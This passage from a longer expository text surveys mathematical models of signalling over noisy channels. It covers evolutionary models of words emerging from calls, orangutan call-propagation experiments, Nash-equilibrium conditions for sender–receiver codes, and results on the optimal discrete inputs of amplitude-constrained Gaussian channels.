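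### Father, mother and food

Plotkin and Nowak work through a language with three sounds, a, m and p. They place the sounds on a line at 3/4, 1/4 and 0 and let similarity fall off as exp(−5d) with the distance d between them. The positions are only for illustration and have nothing to do with English phonetics. The resulting errors are:

| Sound sent | Hear p | Hear m | Hear a |
|---|---|---|---|
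| p | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| m | 21% | 73% | 6% |
| a | 2% | 7% | 90% |

The population uses three of the nine possible strings of length two: *pa* for father, *ma* for mother and *mm* for food. With this language, the proportional guesser scored 1.96 out of 3 and the maximum-likelihood receiver, who always picks the most likely meaning, scored 2.35.

The maximum-likelihood receiver also interprets the six strings that aren't words, taking *aa* to mean mother and *am*, *ap*, *mp*, *pm* and *pp* to mean food. These corrected mishearings account for 0.46 of the 2.35 points. The receiver understands *mm* 94% of the time, but *ma* only 72% and *pa* only 69%, because those two differ only in the easily confused m and p.

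Plotkin and Nowak also let the speaker make errors, choosing each of the two incorrect words with probability ε. With the proportional receiver, the payoff falls as ε rises from zero. At ε = 1/3, the speaker picks among the three words at random, and the payoff is about 1, the same as for babbling.

The simulation in which proportional guessers evolved towards the better decoding also used this language. Each child copied its parent's receiver matrix, with a 0.4% chance of a mutation that shifted every entry by a random amount of up to 0.212. By the end, a typical receiver interpreted the three real words correctly at least 99% of the time. It was less consistent on some of the strings that aren't words, taking *am* to mean food only 81% of the time. Receivers hear *am* in fewer than one in fifty utterances, so there was probably little selection on how they interpreted it. The words and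 the sound errors stayed fixed throughout, so the simulation shows error correction evolving in listeners, but not single calls turning into words.

The capacity of this channel is about 0.80 bits per sound, roughly half of the 1.58 bits that three perfectly clear sounds would carry. To reach it, the sender has to use the sound a 43% of the time, p 38% and m only 19%. By the theorem, there are languages with about 2^(0.79·l) words of length l that become more reliable as l grows. At length 20, that rate gives about 57,000 words out of 3.5 billion possible strings. But because the rate is so close to capacity, the words may have to be much longer than 20 sounds before errors become rare.

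### Which strings to leave out

The same error table gives the payoff of other vocabularies, if the receiver always makes the likeliest guess:

| Vocabulary | Payoff F | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| a, m, p (single sounds) | 2.40 | 80% |
| *pa*, *ma*, *mm* | 2.35 | 78% |
| *aa*, *mm*, *pp* | 2.44 | 81% |
| *ap*, *pa*, *pp* | 2.76 | 92% |
| *aa*, *ap*, *pa*, *pp* | 3.56 | 89% |
| All nine strings | 5.75 | 64% |

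The words for father, mother and food are slightly less reliable than three single sounds would have been. Reliability depends on which strings the language uses, and making words longer doesn't help in itself. If the language avoids the sound m, which is easy to confuse with p, four states can be named more reliably than three were in the original language.

The last row shows the limits of the argument for leaving strings unused. With nine equally valuable states, using all nine strings earns the most, as it always does on a fixed channel when all errors are equally bad. Spare strings help in two situations.

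Using only some of the possible strings as words makes sense in two situations. The first is when there are fewer things to name than strings, as with the three family words, so the language loses nothing by spreading its words out. The second is when misunderstandings do harm. Suppose each wrong guess loses c points, and a sender with only four words keeps quiet about the other five states, which then earn nothing. Nine words earn 5.75 − 3.25c and four earn 3.56 − 0.44c, so the smaller vocabulary is better once a misunderstanding loses more than about 0.8 points. In both situations the vocabulary can still grow, because longer words make room for more of them.

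Plotkin and Nowak describe the step from calls to words as a transition from analogue to digital communication. The language keeps a small alphabet of sounds that receivers can tell apart, and all further growth comes from combining them. Their word model takes the number of sounds, m, as given, so any case for a small m has to come from the crowding of single signals.

Human vocabularies leave most possible strings of sounds unused. Nowak (2000), in *The Basic Reproductive Ratio of a Word*, cites an estimate that an American who finishes high school knows about 45,000 words, or nearer 60,000 including names and foreign words. Twenty sounds are enough to make 60,000 strings of at most four sounds. Daniel Nettle found that real words are longer, averaging 6.2 sounds across ten languages, with a range from 3.65 to 8.69.

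But spare strings aren't necessarily there to correct errors. Every language has rules about which sounds can follow which, so *zad* could be an English word but *zbad* couldn't. The words a language has also aren't well spread out. Keogh, Culbertson and Kirby (2026), in *The lexicon adapts to competing communicative pressures*, start from the finding that words within a language resemble one another more than its sound rules require. Common words tend to be the most alike.

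Keogh and her co-authors tested an explanation for this in a simulation where pairs of agents had 20 meanings to communicate, each with an eight-letter word. The words began as random strings that typically differed from one another in nearly every position, like the vocabularies Shannon's proof relies on. When the only pressure was to be understood, the words became as different from one another as possible. When the only pressure was to reuse familiar sounds, which are easier to produce, the words became as similar as possible. Vocabularies like those of real languages appeared only under both pressures. Human participants who learned a small artificial language behaved in much the same way, although they adopted a variety of strategies when both tasks were made difficult. So noise does make words more distinct, but in real languages the effort of speaking limits this effect.

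### The price of longer words

The theorem sets no limit on word length. Plotkin and Nowak say that words would stop growing because longer ones are harder to remember and take longer to pronounce.

If selection acts on payoff per unit of time, there can be a best word length. With nine equally valuable states and the sounds a, m and p, single sounds earn 2.40 points per sound. Words of two sounds earn 5.75 / 2 = 2.88. Words of three sounds can't earn more than 2.70, because the channel's capacity implies that at least 10% of messages go wrong. Words of four sounds can't earn more than 9 / 4 = 2.25, even if the receiver never makes a mistake. Two sounds is therefore the best length. This result depends on the number of states being limited to nine. With an endless supply of equally valuable states, payoff would grow exponentially with word length while time grew only in proportion to it,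 so longer words would always earn more per unit of time.

Memory limits the number of words a language can keep. In Nowak's model, a child hears a language from B people and learns a given word from each of them with probability Q. The word can spread from a few speakers only if B × Q is greater than one, much as an infection spreads only if each case causes more than one other. Rare words are heard too seldom to meet this condition. Nowak assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), which is roughly true of real languages. Plotkin and Nowak calculate that if children remember a word after one hearing with probability 0.1, each person needs to hear about 5,000 words, counting repeats, to maintain a language of 100 words, and about a million to maintain one of 10,000.

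This memory limit would exist even if no one ever misheard a word. It leaves room for redundancy, because a population that can remember only so many words has more strings of sounds than it needs and can use the ones that are easy to tell apart. Combining words into sentences gets around the limit, because speakers can build and understand sentences they have never heard.

Evidence from real languages is more relevant to the drawback of long words than to noise. Nettle, in *Coevolution of Phonology and the Lexicon in Twelve Languages of West Africa*, found that languages with more sounds tend to have shorter words. This would be expected with or without errors, because a larger set of sounds can form more short words. *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023) found more support for the idea that word lengths keep utterances as short as possible than for the idea that they keep information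 flowing at a steady rate suited to the channel.

*How Does Word Length Evolve in Written Chinese?* reports that Chinese words grew longer over two thousand years and takes this as support for the error limit. Its explanation is that combining existing signs is more efficient than inventing new ones. That is a good reason to build words from parts, but it would apply even if nobody ever misread a sign. A computer model in *Naming a Structured World* produced words that averaged around three units without any explicit limit on length, so short words are weak evidence that long words are at a disadvantage.

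Zuidema and de Boer object to the theory because a word of two sounds takes longer than a call of one. They argue that the fair comparison is with a single call held for just as long, which also gives the receiver more evidence of which call it is. The vocabulary *aa*, *mm*, *pp* roughly represents such held calls, if the receiver in effect hears each sound twice. It scores 2.44, hardly more than the 2.40 of the short calls, while the nine combinations score 5.75 in the same time. In this example, combination still does better when the time is equal, provided there are more than a few things to say.

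Their other objection is harder to answer. Combination has to pay when almost nobody does it yet. An analysis by Nowak and Krakauer, written for grammar but easy to adapt to sounds, has everybody using a mixture of whole calls and combinations, and finds that a language with a larger share of combinations can always invade. Zuidema and de Boer reply that this takes for granted listeners who already understand combinations, however rare these are, and ignores what it costs to learn and remember two systems at once. In their own model, each signal is a path through a space of sounds. They find a series of small changes that leads from unstructured signals to ones with shared parts, each an advantage even to the first individual that has it. (Whether a code is an equilibrium once everyone uses it is a separate question.)

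Other primates, such as gibbons and chimpanzees, build long calls from a stock of notes, but Zuidema and de Boer point out that rearranging the notes doesn't appear to change the call's meaning. Plotkin and Nowak's theory concerns combinations in which rearranging the sounds changes the meaning.

### Orangutan calls in the forest

Adriano Lameira and colleagues tested one premise of the theory in 2021, in *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models*. If words evolved to overcome errors in the channel, our ancestors' calls should have lost information on the way to the listener. Orangutans are a convenient stand-in for those ancestors because they combine a consonant-like call, the kiss-squeak, with a vowel-like one, the grumph, into something resembling a syllable.

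The researchers played recordings of both calls through a loudspeaker in a Sumatran rainforest, where dense vegetation makes it hard for sound to travel. They re-recorded the calls every 25 metres up to 100 metres, beyond which they were too faint to analyse. This gave 7,826 calls, including the originals. The researchers measured four features of each call, such as its duration and strongest frequency, and used a statistical classifier to identify which individual had called, in what context and from which population.

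All four features changed significantly with distance, but the classifier still performed well above chance. Its performance declined significantly only in recognising individuals from their grumphs, and only in the stricter of two versions of the analysis. Lameira and colleagues conclude that the results refute the mathematical models. They add that our ancestors' move from forest to open savannah should have made the channel clearer, whereas the theory requires the move to have been a source of error.

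The statistics are too weak to support so strong a conclusion. The test for information loss was a rank correlation across five distances, and with only five points, a decline must be unbroken to be significant at the 5% level. The classifier's accuracy at recognising individuals fell at every step for grumphs. It also fell overall for kiss-squeaks, but the correlations of −0.9 and −0.8 in the two versions of the analysis were not significant. The team chose calm, dry early mornings, when other animals made the least noise. A classifier working from careful measurements may also do better or worse than an orangutan.

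The information was also different from the kind in the models. A caller's voice carries its identity and origin whether or not the caller means to convey them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test learned meanings, although they see no evidence that these would travel differently. More importantly, the error limit concerns confusion between similar signals as a repertoire fills up. Kiss-squeaks are centred at about 4,000 hertz and grumphs at about 250, and if animals keep to a few distinct calls, as the theory holds, we would expect calls like these to survive the trip. The study is stronger evidence against the historical claim that a noisy habitat drove our ancestors to invent words. If most of the information in a call survives 100 metres of rainforest, the errors that made words worthwhile probably had another source, perhaps listeners having too many similar calls to choose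 between.

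## Nash codes: when a code for a noisy channel is an equilibrium

Shannon's coding theorem shows what an engineer can achieve by choosing the encoder and decoder together, assuming both then follow the design. Speakers and listeners have no engineer, and either can depart from the shared code. If one of them gains by doing so, the code won't last as a common standard. Hernández and von Stengel worked out which codes give neither side anything to gain by departing alone. Unlike most of the earlier results about populations, theirs hold for noisy channels.

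### The two conditions

A fixed channel turns the sender's input x into output y with probability p(y | x). An input may be a string of symbols, sent by using the channel several times with independent errors. Chance picks state i with probability qᵢ. The sender's *code* assigns an input xᵢ, the *codeword*, to each state i, and several states may share a codeword. If the receiver guesses state i correctly, the sender gets uᵢ and the receiver gets vᵢ. If the guess is wrong, both get nothing. Both players therefore always want the receiver to be right, but they may disagree about which states matter most.

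By the rule from the basic model, the receiver's best response to output y is to guess the state with the largest value of

qᵢ · vᵢ · p(y | xᵢ).

Hernández and von Stengel call the product qᵢvᵢ the *weight* of the state. Let Yᵢ be the set of outputs that the receiver takes to mean state i. The sender's condition is that, in every state i, no other input x̂ is more likely to produce an output in that set:

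Σ p(y | xᵢ) ≥ Σ p(y | x̂), with both sums over the outputs y in Yᵢ.

The sender's own values uᵢ don't appear in this condition because the sender already knows the state when it chooses an input, and can only affect the chance that the receiver guesses right. A code that meets the condition when the receiver decodes optimally is a *Nash code*.

### Six codes for two predators

Hernández and von Stengel show with a channel of three symbols that some codes fail. Their example is easier to follow with the monkeys' two predators as the states and three calls, 0, 1 and 2, as the symbols:

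| Call sent | Hear 0 | Hear 1 | Hear 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Leopards and eagles are equally common. A correct guess is worth 6 to the receiver for a leopard and 4 for an eagle, so the weights are 3 and 2. To the sender, a correct guess is worth 2 for a leopard and 8 for an eagle.

Suppose the sender uses call 0 for leopards and call 1 for eagles, written as the codebook 0,1. A receiver who hears 0 compares 3 × 0.70 = 2.10 for the leopard with 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 for the eagle, and guesses leopard. After hearing 1, the receiver compares 0.45 with 1.00, and after hearing 2, 0.45 with 0.50, so the guess is eagle in both cases.

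Suppose the sender has seen an eagle. Call 1 produces a 1 or a 2 with probability 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, but call 2, which the code doesn't use, does so with probability 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. The sender does better by switching to call 2, so 0,1 isn't a Nash code.

The same calculation for all six codebooks with two different calls gives:

| Codebook (leopard, eagle) | Heard calls read as leopard | Heard calls read as eagle | Leopard understood | Eagle understood | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff | Nash code? |
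|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 70% | 75% | 3.70 | 3.60 | No |
| 0,2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 85% | 60% | 3.25 | 3.75 | Yes |
| 1,0 | 1, 2 | 0 | 75% | 70% | 3.55 | 3.65 | No |
| 1,2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 3.15 | 3.45 | No |
| 2,0 | 1, 2 | 0 | 80% | 70% | 3.60 | 3.80 | Yes |
| 2,1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 80% | 50% | 2.80 | 3.40 | No |

The codebook 0,1 is not an equilibrium, even though it is the best of the six for the sender. Switching to call 2 for eagles raises the sender's payoff from 3.70 to 3.90, but only while the receiver keeps decoding as before. Once the receiver adapts to the new code, it reads call 1 as leopard, and the sender's payoff drops to 3.25. The sender cannot commit to 0,1 in this game, though it would be better off if it could.

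With 2,0, the receiver takes call 0 to mean an eagle and the other two calls to mean a leopard. A sender who sees an eagle needs the receiver to hear 0, and call 0 is the most likely to be heard as 0. A sender who sees a leopard needs the receiver to hear 1 or 2, and the chance of that is 80% with call 2, 75% with call 1 and 30% with call 0. With 0,2, the sender needs the receiver to hear 2 for an eagle and anything but 2 for a leopard. Call 2 is best for the eagle, at 60%, and call 0 is best for the leopard, at 85%.

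The deviation from 0,1 works because the code leaves call 2 free, but using every call doesn't always prevent it. Suppose there are also snakes, as common as the other predators but worth only 1 to the receiver, and the sender uses call 2 for them. A receiver who hears 2 still guesses eagle, because a snake is worth too little. The sender can then get the receiver to identify eagles more reliably by using call 2 for them instead.

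Hernández and von Stengel give two conditions that together make a code a Nash code. Each output must be more likely to come from its own input than from any other, and the receiver must trace each output to a different input.

### Why the receiver's favourite code is an equilibrium

The codebook with the highest payoff for the receiver, 2,0, is a Nash code. A code is *receiver-optimal* if no other code gives the receiver a higher payoff when the receiver decodes each code as well as possible. Hernández and von Stengel prove that every receiver-optimal code is a Nash code, on any channel.

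Let V(c, d) be the receiver's payoff from code c and decoding rule d. The proof supposes that c is receiver-optimal and d is the best response to c, but that c is not a Nash code, and derives a contradiction in three steps.

1. Since c is not a Nash code, there is a state i in which some other input x̂ gives a higher chance of a right guess. Let c′ be the code that uses x̂ in state i and is otherwise the same as c.
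2. If the receiver keeps the decoding rule d, nothing changes in the other states, and it guesses state i correctly more often. The receiver gains from this as well as the sender, so V(c′, d) > V(c, d).
3. The receiver can then switch to the best response to c′, which we can call d′. This can't lower its payoff, so V(c′, d′) ≥ V(c′, d) > V(c, d). But then c was not receiver-optimal.

When the two players value every state equally, the theorem is close to obvious, because they share one payoff and neither can gain by moving away from its maximum. The proof shows that the theorem still holds when they disagree about which states matter. The proof fails for the sender's favourite code at the third step, because the receiver adapts in its own interest and this may hurt the sender, as it did with the codebook 0,1.

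The proof changes only one codeword, so a weaker condition is enough. A code is *locally receiver-optimal* if changing any single codeword, and then letting the receiver adapt, never raises the receiver's payoff. Every such code is also a Nash code. One example is the codebook 0,2, which gives the receiver 3.75. Changing one codeword leads to 1,2 (payoff 3.45), 0,1 (3.60) or babbling (3). The codebook 2,0 is better for the receiver, but switching to it requires changing both codewords.

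Players can find a Nash code by improving one codeword at a time. Suppose they start from 2,1. The sender gains by announcing leopards with call 0 instead of call 2, since this raises the chance of a right guess from 80% to 85%. The code is now 0,1. The sender then changes it to 0,2, and the process stops. The receiver's payoff rises from 3.40 to 3.60 to 3.75. Such a process must end, because there are finitely many codes and the receiver's payoff goes up at every step. But it can end at a code that isn't the best one, as it does here.

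This resembles a *potential game*, in which a single function rises exactly when a player raises its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. The receiver's payoff is such a function if we replace the sender with agents who each choose the codeword for one state. This replacement doesn't change the equilibria, because a sender who can gain by changing several codewords can also gain by changing just one of them.

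With a single sender, however, the receiver's payoff is not always a potential function. A sender who changes two codewords together may gain in the state it cares about but lose in the state the receiver cares about. In one case Hernández and von Stengel calculate for the three-call channel, such a change raises the sender's payoff from 1.35 to 1.40 and cuts the receiver's from 2.55 to 1.70.

Babbling shows why local receiver-optimality is a stricter test than a local maximum of the potential. If the sender uses call 0 for both predators, the receiver always guesses leopard, and no player can raise the receiver's payoff by acting alone. But if the sender starts using call 2 for eagles and the receiver adapts, the receiver's payoff rises from 3 to 3.75.

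### On a binary channel, every code is an equilibrium

On a channel with only two symbols, no code fails in the way 0,1 did. Hernández and von Stengel prove that every code on this channel is a Nash code, provided the receiver decodes optimally and breaks ties consistently, in a sense that the next example makes precise. The result holds for strings of any fixed length, with independent errors. It requires that the probability ε₀ that a 0 arrives as a 1 and the probability ε₁ that a 1 arrives as a 0 are both above zero and sum to less than one.

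To see why, suppose the sender changes one digit of the codeword for state i, and hold fixed the other digits of the output. The output can then either agree or disagree with the codeword at that digit. Agreement is evidence for state i against every state whose codeword has the other digit in that place, and it doesn't affect the comparison with the remaining states. So if the receiver would guess i after the output that disagrees, it would also guess i after the one that agrees. Sending the prescribed digit makes agreement more likely, by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, so changing the digit can't help. If an input differs from the codeword in several places, correcting the digits one at a time leads back to the codeword, and no correction lowers the chance of a right guess.

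The theorem applies to poor codes as well as good ones. Take two equally likely states and a channel that flips each digit 10% of the time. With the codewords 000 and 111, the receiver is right 97% of the time, as before. With 000 and 001, it is right only 90% of the time, but the code is still an equilibrium. The first two digits are always sent as 0, so the receiver gains nothing by looking at them. While it looks only at the last digit, the sender can't improve accuracy by changing the codewords.

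In an earlier version of their paper, Hernández and von Stengel take this result to mean that engineers can design binary codes for speed and reliability without worrying about incentives. They add that whether a code is an equilibrium has nothing to do with its quality, which may explain why inefficient protocols, such as very bureaucratic ones, persist.

Some of these bad equilibria are precarious, though, because the theorem shows only that nobody gains by deviating from a binary code, and some deviations lose nothing either. While receivers look only at the last digit, a sender who uses 111 instead of 001 does just as well, so the change could spread through a population by drift. Once more than a tenth of senders had switched, a receiver who heard 110 would do better to guess the second state, and the first two digits would start to affect receivers' guesses.

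The proof also covers channels with more symbols if the chance of wrongly receiving a given symbol is the same whichever other symbol the sender transmitted. An error table computed from equally similar signals has this property, so every code on such a channel is a Nash code, as long as the table stays the same when players change strategies. The three-call channel lacks this property because the receiver wrongly hears 0 25% of the time after call 1 but 20% of the time after call 2.

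### How ties can break the result

A tie occurs when two or more states are equally good guesses. Hernández and von Stengel show that the way the receiver resolves ties can decide whether a code is an equilibrium. They take four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3, with the codewords 000, 100, 010 and 001, and a channel that flips either digit with the same probability. The receiver has a unique best guess when it hears one of the codewords. The other four strings all produce ties:

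| String heard | Tied states | Guess under a circular rule | Guess under a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules are best responses because the receiver does equally well choosing any of the tied states. Under the circular rule, the receiver guesses state 1 after hearing 100, 110 or 111. With a 10% chance of error per digit, a sender who transmits the codeword 100 in state 1 succeeds with probability 0.729 + 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.819. Sending 110 instead raises the probability to 0.081 + 0.729 + 0.081 = 0.891, so the code is not a Nash code under this rule.

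The trouble is that the receiver picks state 1 when it ties with both 2 and 3, but not when it ties with 3 alone. Hernández and von Stengel require tie-breaking to be *monotonic*, meaning that adding states to a tie never makes the receiver more likely to choose one already in it. Under the fixed order, the receiver guesses state 1 whenever the first digit it hears is a 1. Sending 100 then succeeds 90% of the time, and no other string does better.

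The receiver can meet this mild requirement by choosing at random among the tied states or by always preferring states in a fixed order. If the receiver doesn't randomise and its rule has to cover every possible tie among up to three states, a fixed order is the only way to meet it. Ties disappear if the weights of the states differ even slightly in the right way.

A channel on which some errors never happen is a more serious exception. Suppose a 0 always arrives intact and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability 0.1. There are two states, with the codewords 00 and 01. If the sender follows the code, the receiver never hears 10 or 11, so how it would interpret them doesn't affect its payoff. But if it would take both to mean the second state, the sender can transmit 11 instead of 01 and raise its success rate in that state from 90% to 99%. The sender does better with an unused string than with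 the prescribed codeword, which is also why 0,1 failed on the three-call channel.

The code with four codewords also shows that a binary Nash code need not be receiver-optimal, even locally. With the fixed order and 10% errors, the receiver guesses right 79.2% of the time. Replacing the codeword 100 with 110 and letting the receiver adapt raises this to 81%.

### Shannon's decoder is not always a best response

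A standard proof of Shannon's theorem uses a decoding rule called *joint typicality*. For each codeword x and the received string y, both of length n, the receiver compares −(1/n) log₂ p(x, y) with its long-run expected value, the joint entropy H(X, Y). If the two are close enough for exactly one codeword, the receiver decodes y as that codeword. Otherwise it declares an error. The rule makes the proof tractable, but it selects a codeword for which the amount of noise would be *normal*, whereas the receiver needs the most likely codeword.

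Hernández, Urbano and Vila (2010), in *Nash Equilibrium and information transmission coding and decoding rules*, give examples in which each player would rather deviate. Their channel flips a 0 with probability 0.1 and a 1 with probability 0.2, and there are two equally likely states. In one example, the codewords are 010 and 011, and the receiver hears 010. The probability of this output is 0.648 if the sender sent 010 and 0.144 if it sent 011. But an error-free transmission of 010 has unusually few errors, which puts it just outside the example's tolerance for a typical pair. Under the decoding rule, the receiver must therefore guess 011, although 010 is four and a half times as likely.

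The other example uses the codewords 00000 and 00011. Joint typicality leaves 12 of the 32 possible outputs undecided, and Hernández and colleagues assign each of these to the codeword that comes closer to being typical. The receiver then interprets 00000 as the second state, even though 00000 arrives intact 59% of the time when it is sent to signal the first. In the first state, the prescribed codeword succeeds only 22% of the time. If the sender deliberately alters it and transmits 11100 instead, it succeeds 80% of the time.

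The strings in these examples are very short, while Shannon's theorem concerns long ones, for which the rule rarely goes wrong. The examples also don't contradict the theorem's conclusion that reliable communication is possible. If the states are equally likely and equally valuable, the most reliable code of a given length is receiver-optimal, so it is a Nash code, and it is at least as reliable as any code of that length in Shannon's proof. On a binary channel, any set of codewords becomes an equilibrium if the receiver decodes by best response instead of joint typicality and breaks ties consistently.

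### Equilibrium and the number of messages

These results don't favour a small repertoire. The binary-channel theorem implies that the repertoires of two, four and eight strings in the earlier example with eight states are all equilibria, and so is babbling. The equilibrium condition allows the players to leave most strings unused but gives them no reason to. If they chose the receiver-optimal code, they would use all eight strings, because that repertoire gives the highest payoff.

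Unequal values can leave a state without an effective message, as happened to the snakes. Once the sender has taken over call 2 for eagles, call 1 is free for snakes. But a receiver who hears call 1 will guess leopard, whether or not the sender uses it for snakes. The sender does just as well announcing snakes with call 0 or call 2. The players can therefore use either two or three calls in equilibrium, with the same payoffs.

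The number of states the receiver ever guesses also depends on the length of the strings. *Pragmatic Languages with Universal Grammars*, by Hernández, Urbano and Vila, studies a code that the sender can fix without knowing how likely or how valuable the states are. The code divides each string into as many blocks as there are states. The codeword for a state has 0s in that state's block and 1s everywhere else, so three states and six digits give 001111, 110011 and 111100. Only the receiver takes probabilities and payoffs into account, by setting limits on the number of errors it will tolerate before it prefers another state. The paper proves that this code is an equilibrium for long enough strings. The binary-channel theorem later showed that other codes are equilibria too, but few have such a simple decoding rule.

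In one of their examples, three states have weights of 0.3, 6 and 60, and the channel flips a 0 with probability 10% and a 1 with probability 60%. With strings of three digits, the receiver always guesses the most valuable state, whatever it hears, so the players do no better than by babbling. With six digits, the receiver sometimes guesses the state with weight 6 but never the least valuable one. Hernández and colleagues therefore propose dropping the word for the least valuable state and using 000111 and 111000 for the other two. On this channel, that raises the expected payoff from 60.6 to 61.2, compared with 60 for babbling and 66.3 for perfect communication.

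With a fixed channel and all errors equally bad, a two-word language does better here than a three-word one. The gain comes from moving the two remaining words further apart, so that they differ in all six digits instead of four. Adding a third word to the new pair would do no harm, but it would not help either, because no six-digit string would be strong enough evidence for the receiver to guess a state with so little weight. With nine digits, the original block code gives the receiver strong enough evidence to act on all three words.

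## A continuous channel whose best inputs are finitely many

The codes so far use a fixed list of symbols, such as three calls or the digits 0 and 1, but many real signals come from a continuous range. A singer can hit any pitch between two extremes, and a transmitter can send any voltage up to its maximum. In a standard information-theory model of such a channel, the sender does best by using only a few points in the range.

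The sender picks a number X between −A and A, and the receiver gets

Y = X + Z,

where Z is noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Only the ratio of signal to noise matters, so A is the largest possible signal measured in standard deviations of the noise. The sender chooses how often to use each input, and the aim is to maximise the mutual information between X and Y. The maximum is the channel's capacity.

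For this channel the mutual information equals h(Y) − h(Z), where h is the entropy of a continuous quantity. The sender can't change h(Z), so it should make the output as unpredictable as possible. At A = 2, using just −2 and 2, half the time each, carries 0.91 bits per use, while spreading the inputs evenly over the range carries only about 0.60.

### Smith's theorem

Joel Smith proved in 1971 that for every A exactly one distribution of inputs is best, and that it is symmetric around zero and uses only finitely many points, always including −A and A. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, remark that the best code is in a sense digital even though the channel is analogue. They note that when the interval is very short, the output is most unpredictable if most of the probability is at the two ends. Inputs in the middle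 mostly produce outputs that the ends also produce.

The proof that the number is finite starts from a test for the best distribution. For each input x, let i(x) measure how far the outputs that x produces differ from the outputs the receiver gets overall. (The measure is relative entropy, and its average over the inputs in use is the mutual information.) If some input scored above this average, the sender would gain by using it more often. At the optimum, where the mutual information equals the capacity C, two things must therefore hold:

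- i(x) = C at every input the sender uses, and
- i(x) ≤ C at every other input between −A and A.

*On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) gives the facts that rule out a best distribution with infinitely many points.

1. Infinitely many points in a bounded interval must pile up somewhere.
2. Gaussian noise makes i(x) an *analytic* function, one so smooth that its values on such a pile determine it everywhere. Since i(x) equals C on the pile, it would have to equal C on the whole line, including beyond A, where the sender can't go.
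3. Beyond A, the slope of i(x) is x minus the receiver's average estimate of the input. The receiver knows that no input exceeds A, so its estimate never does either, and the slope is at least x − A. So i(x) rises beyond A and can't be constant.

The first and third steps rely on the bounded range, and the second relies on the noise. The argument doesn't show how many points there are, though, and engineers had no explicit upper bound on the number for almost fifty years.

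### Two points, then three, then four

For small A, the exact answer is now available. Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, proved with computer assistance that

- two points, −A and A, are best up to A ≈ 1.666,
- three points, −A, 0 and A, are best from there to A ≈ 2.907, and
- four points are best from there to A ≈ 4.021, where a fifth appears.

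Smith had shown the two-point result only for A below 0.1. Naresh Sharma and Shlomo Shamai later found the first threshold, but put the second at 2.786, which is too low. Two inputs are best only when the noise is quite strong. At the first threshold, a receiver who has to tell −A from A after a single use of the channel gets it wrong about one time in twenty.

| A | Best inputs | Share of uses not at the ends | Capacity, bits | Best rate with one input fewer |
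|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −2, 0, 2 | 14% | 0.942 | 0.913 |
| 2.5 | −2.5, 0, 2.5 | 24% | 1.118 | 0.975 |
| 3.0 | ±0.39, ±3 | 29% | 1.272 | 1.271 |
| 3.5 | ±0.93, ±3.5 | 37% | 1.409 | 1.388 |
| 3.9 | ±1.17, ±3.9 | 41% | 1.512 | 1.456 |

As A grows past the first threshold, the sender starts to use 0, very rarely at first. At the second threshold, the point at 0 splits into two that move apart, and at the third, a new point appears between them. Barletta and Dytso proved that the number of points can change only at the centre, and by at most one at a time. It is still an open question whether the number can fall as A increases.

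A sender who keeps using the old set of points just past a threshold loses very little, because the loss grows with the square of the distance past the threshold. By the estimates of Liu and colleagues, the loss from using two points instead of three reaches a thousandth of a bit only when A is about 0.06 past the first threshold. So although the theorem gives an exact best number of inputs, using one fewer makes little difference just past a threshold.

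### How fast the number grows

Reducing the noise is the same as increasing A, so the number of points should grow as the noise falls. The question is how fast. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019), in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, gave the first explicit upper bound. For A of at least 1, the number K of points satisfies

√(1 + 2A²/πe) ≤ K < 39.4A² + 19.6A + 8.0,

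with the constants rounded. These bounds are very loose. At A = 4, they place K between 3 and 716, and the right answer is 4.

The lower bound grows in proportion to A and the upper bound in proportion to A². Wang (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*, proved that K/A grows without limit. This disproved a conjecture that Dytso and colleagues had based on numerical evidence, that K grows at the same rate as the lower bound. Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025), in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support*, then showed that K grows at least as fast as A√(log A).

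When A is large, the best input distribution produces an output that is nearly uniform over the range, and its discrepancy from uniform, measured in relative entropy, shrinks at least as fast as 1/A. But K points blurred by Gaussian noise leave a ripple in the output of at least about exp(−c(K/A)²), for some constant c. For the ripple to fit within the discrepancy, (K/A)² must grow at least in proportion to log A, which gives the bound. The new formula gives a higher value than the old one only once A passes roughly 300,000.

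The true growth rate is still unknown. Abbott and Machta used methods from physics to derive a rate of A^(4/3), but their derivation is heuristic. Their rate agrees with some earlier simulations, while others had suggested different rates. Wang attributes this disagreement to limited numerical precision, since for large A the competing distributions produce outputs that differ by about as much as a computer's rounding errors.

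In *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, Barletta and Dytso (2026) asked instead how many points are enough to come within a given tolerance of capacity. For a tolerance of 1/A, or any higher power of 1/A, the number is of order A√(log A). For the much stricter tolerance of e^(−A), they could show only that it lies between that order and A^(3/2). They suggest that the simulations disagreed because each stopped at its own tolerance and counted the points needed for that tolerance rather than for the exact optimum.

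For large A, the sender barely gains by leaving most of the range unused. Wang and colleagues' capacity bounds imply that an even spread of inputs at A = 100 falls short of capacity by at most 0.03 bits out of about 5.6, whereas the shortfall at A = 2 was more than a third of capacity. The best number of inputs is finite at every level of noise, but using only a few makes a real difference only when the noise is a sizeable fraction of the range.

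### Limiting the average power instead

Noise alone doesn't limit the best inputs to a finite set. In the Gaussian channel more familiar from engineering textbooks, the sender may use inputs of any size, so long as the average of X² is at most P. Yao Xie's lecture notes on information theory show that this channel's capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P) bits when the noise has variance 1, and that codes reach it with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which is continuous.

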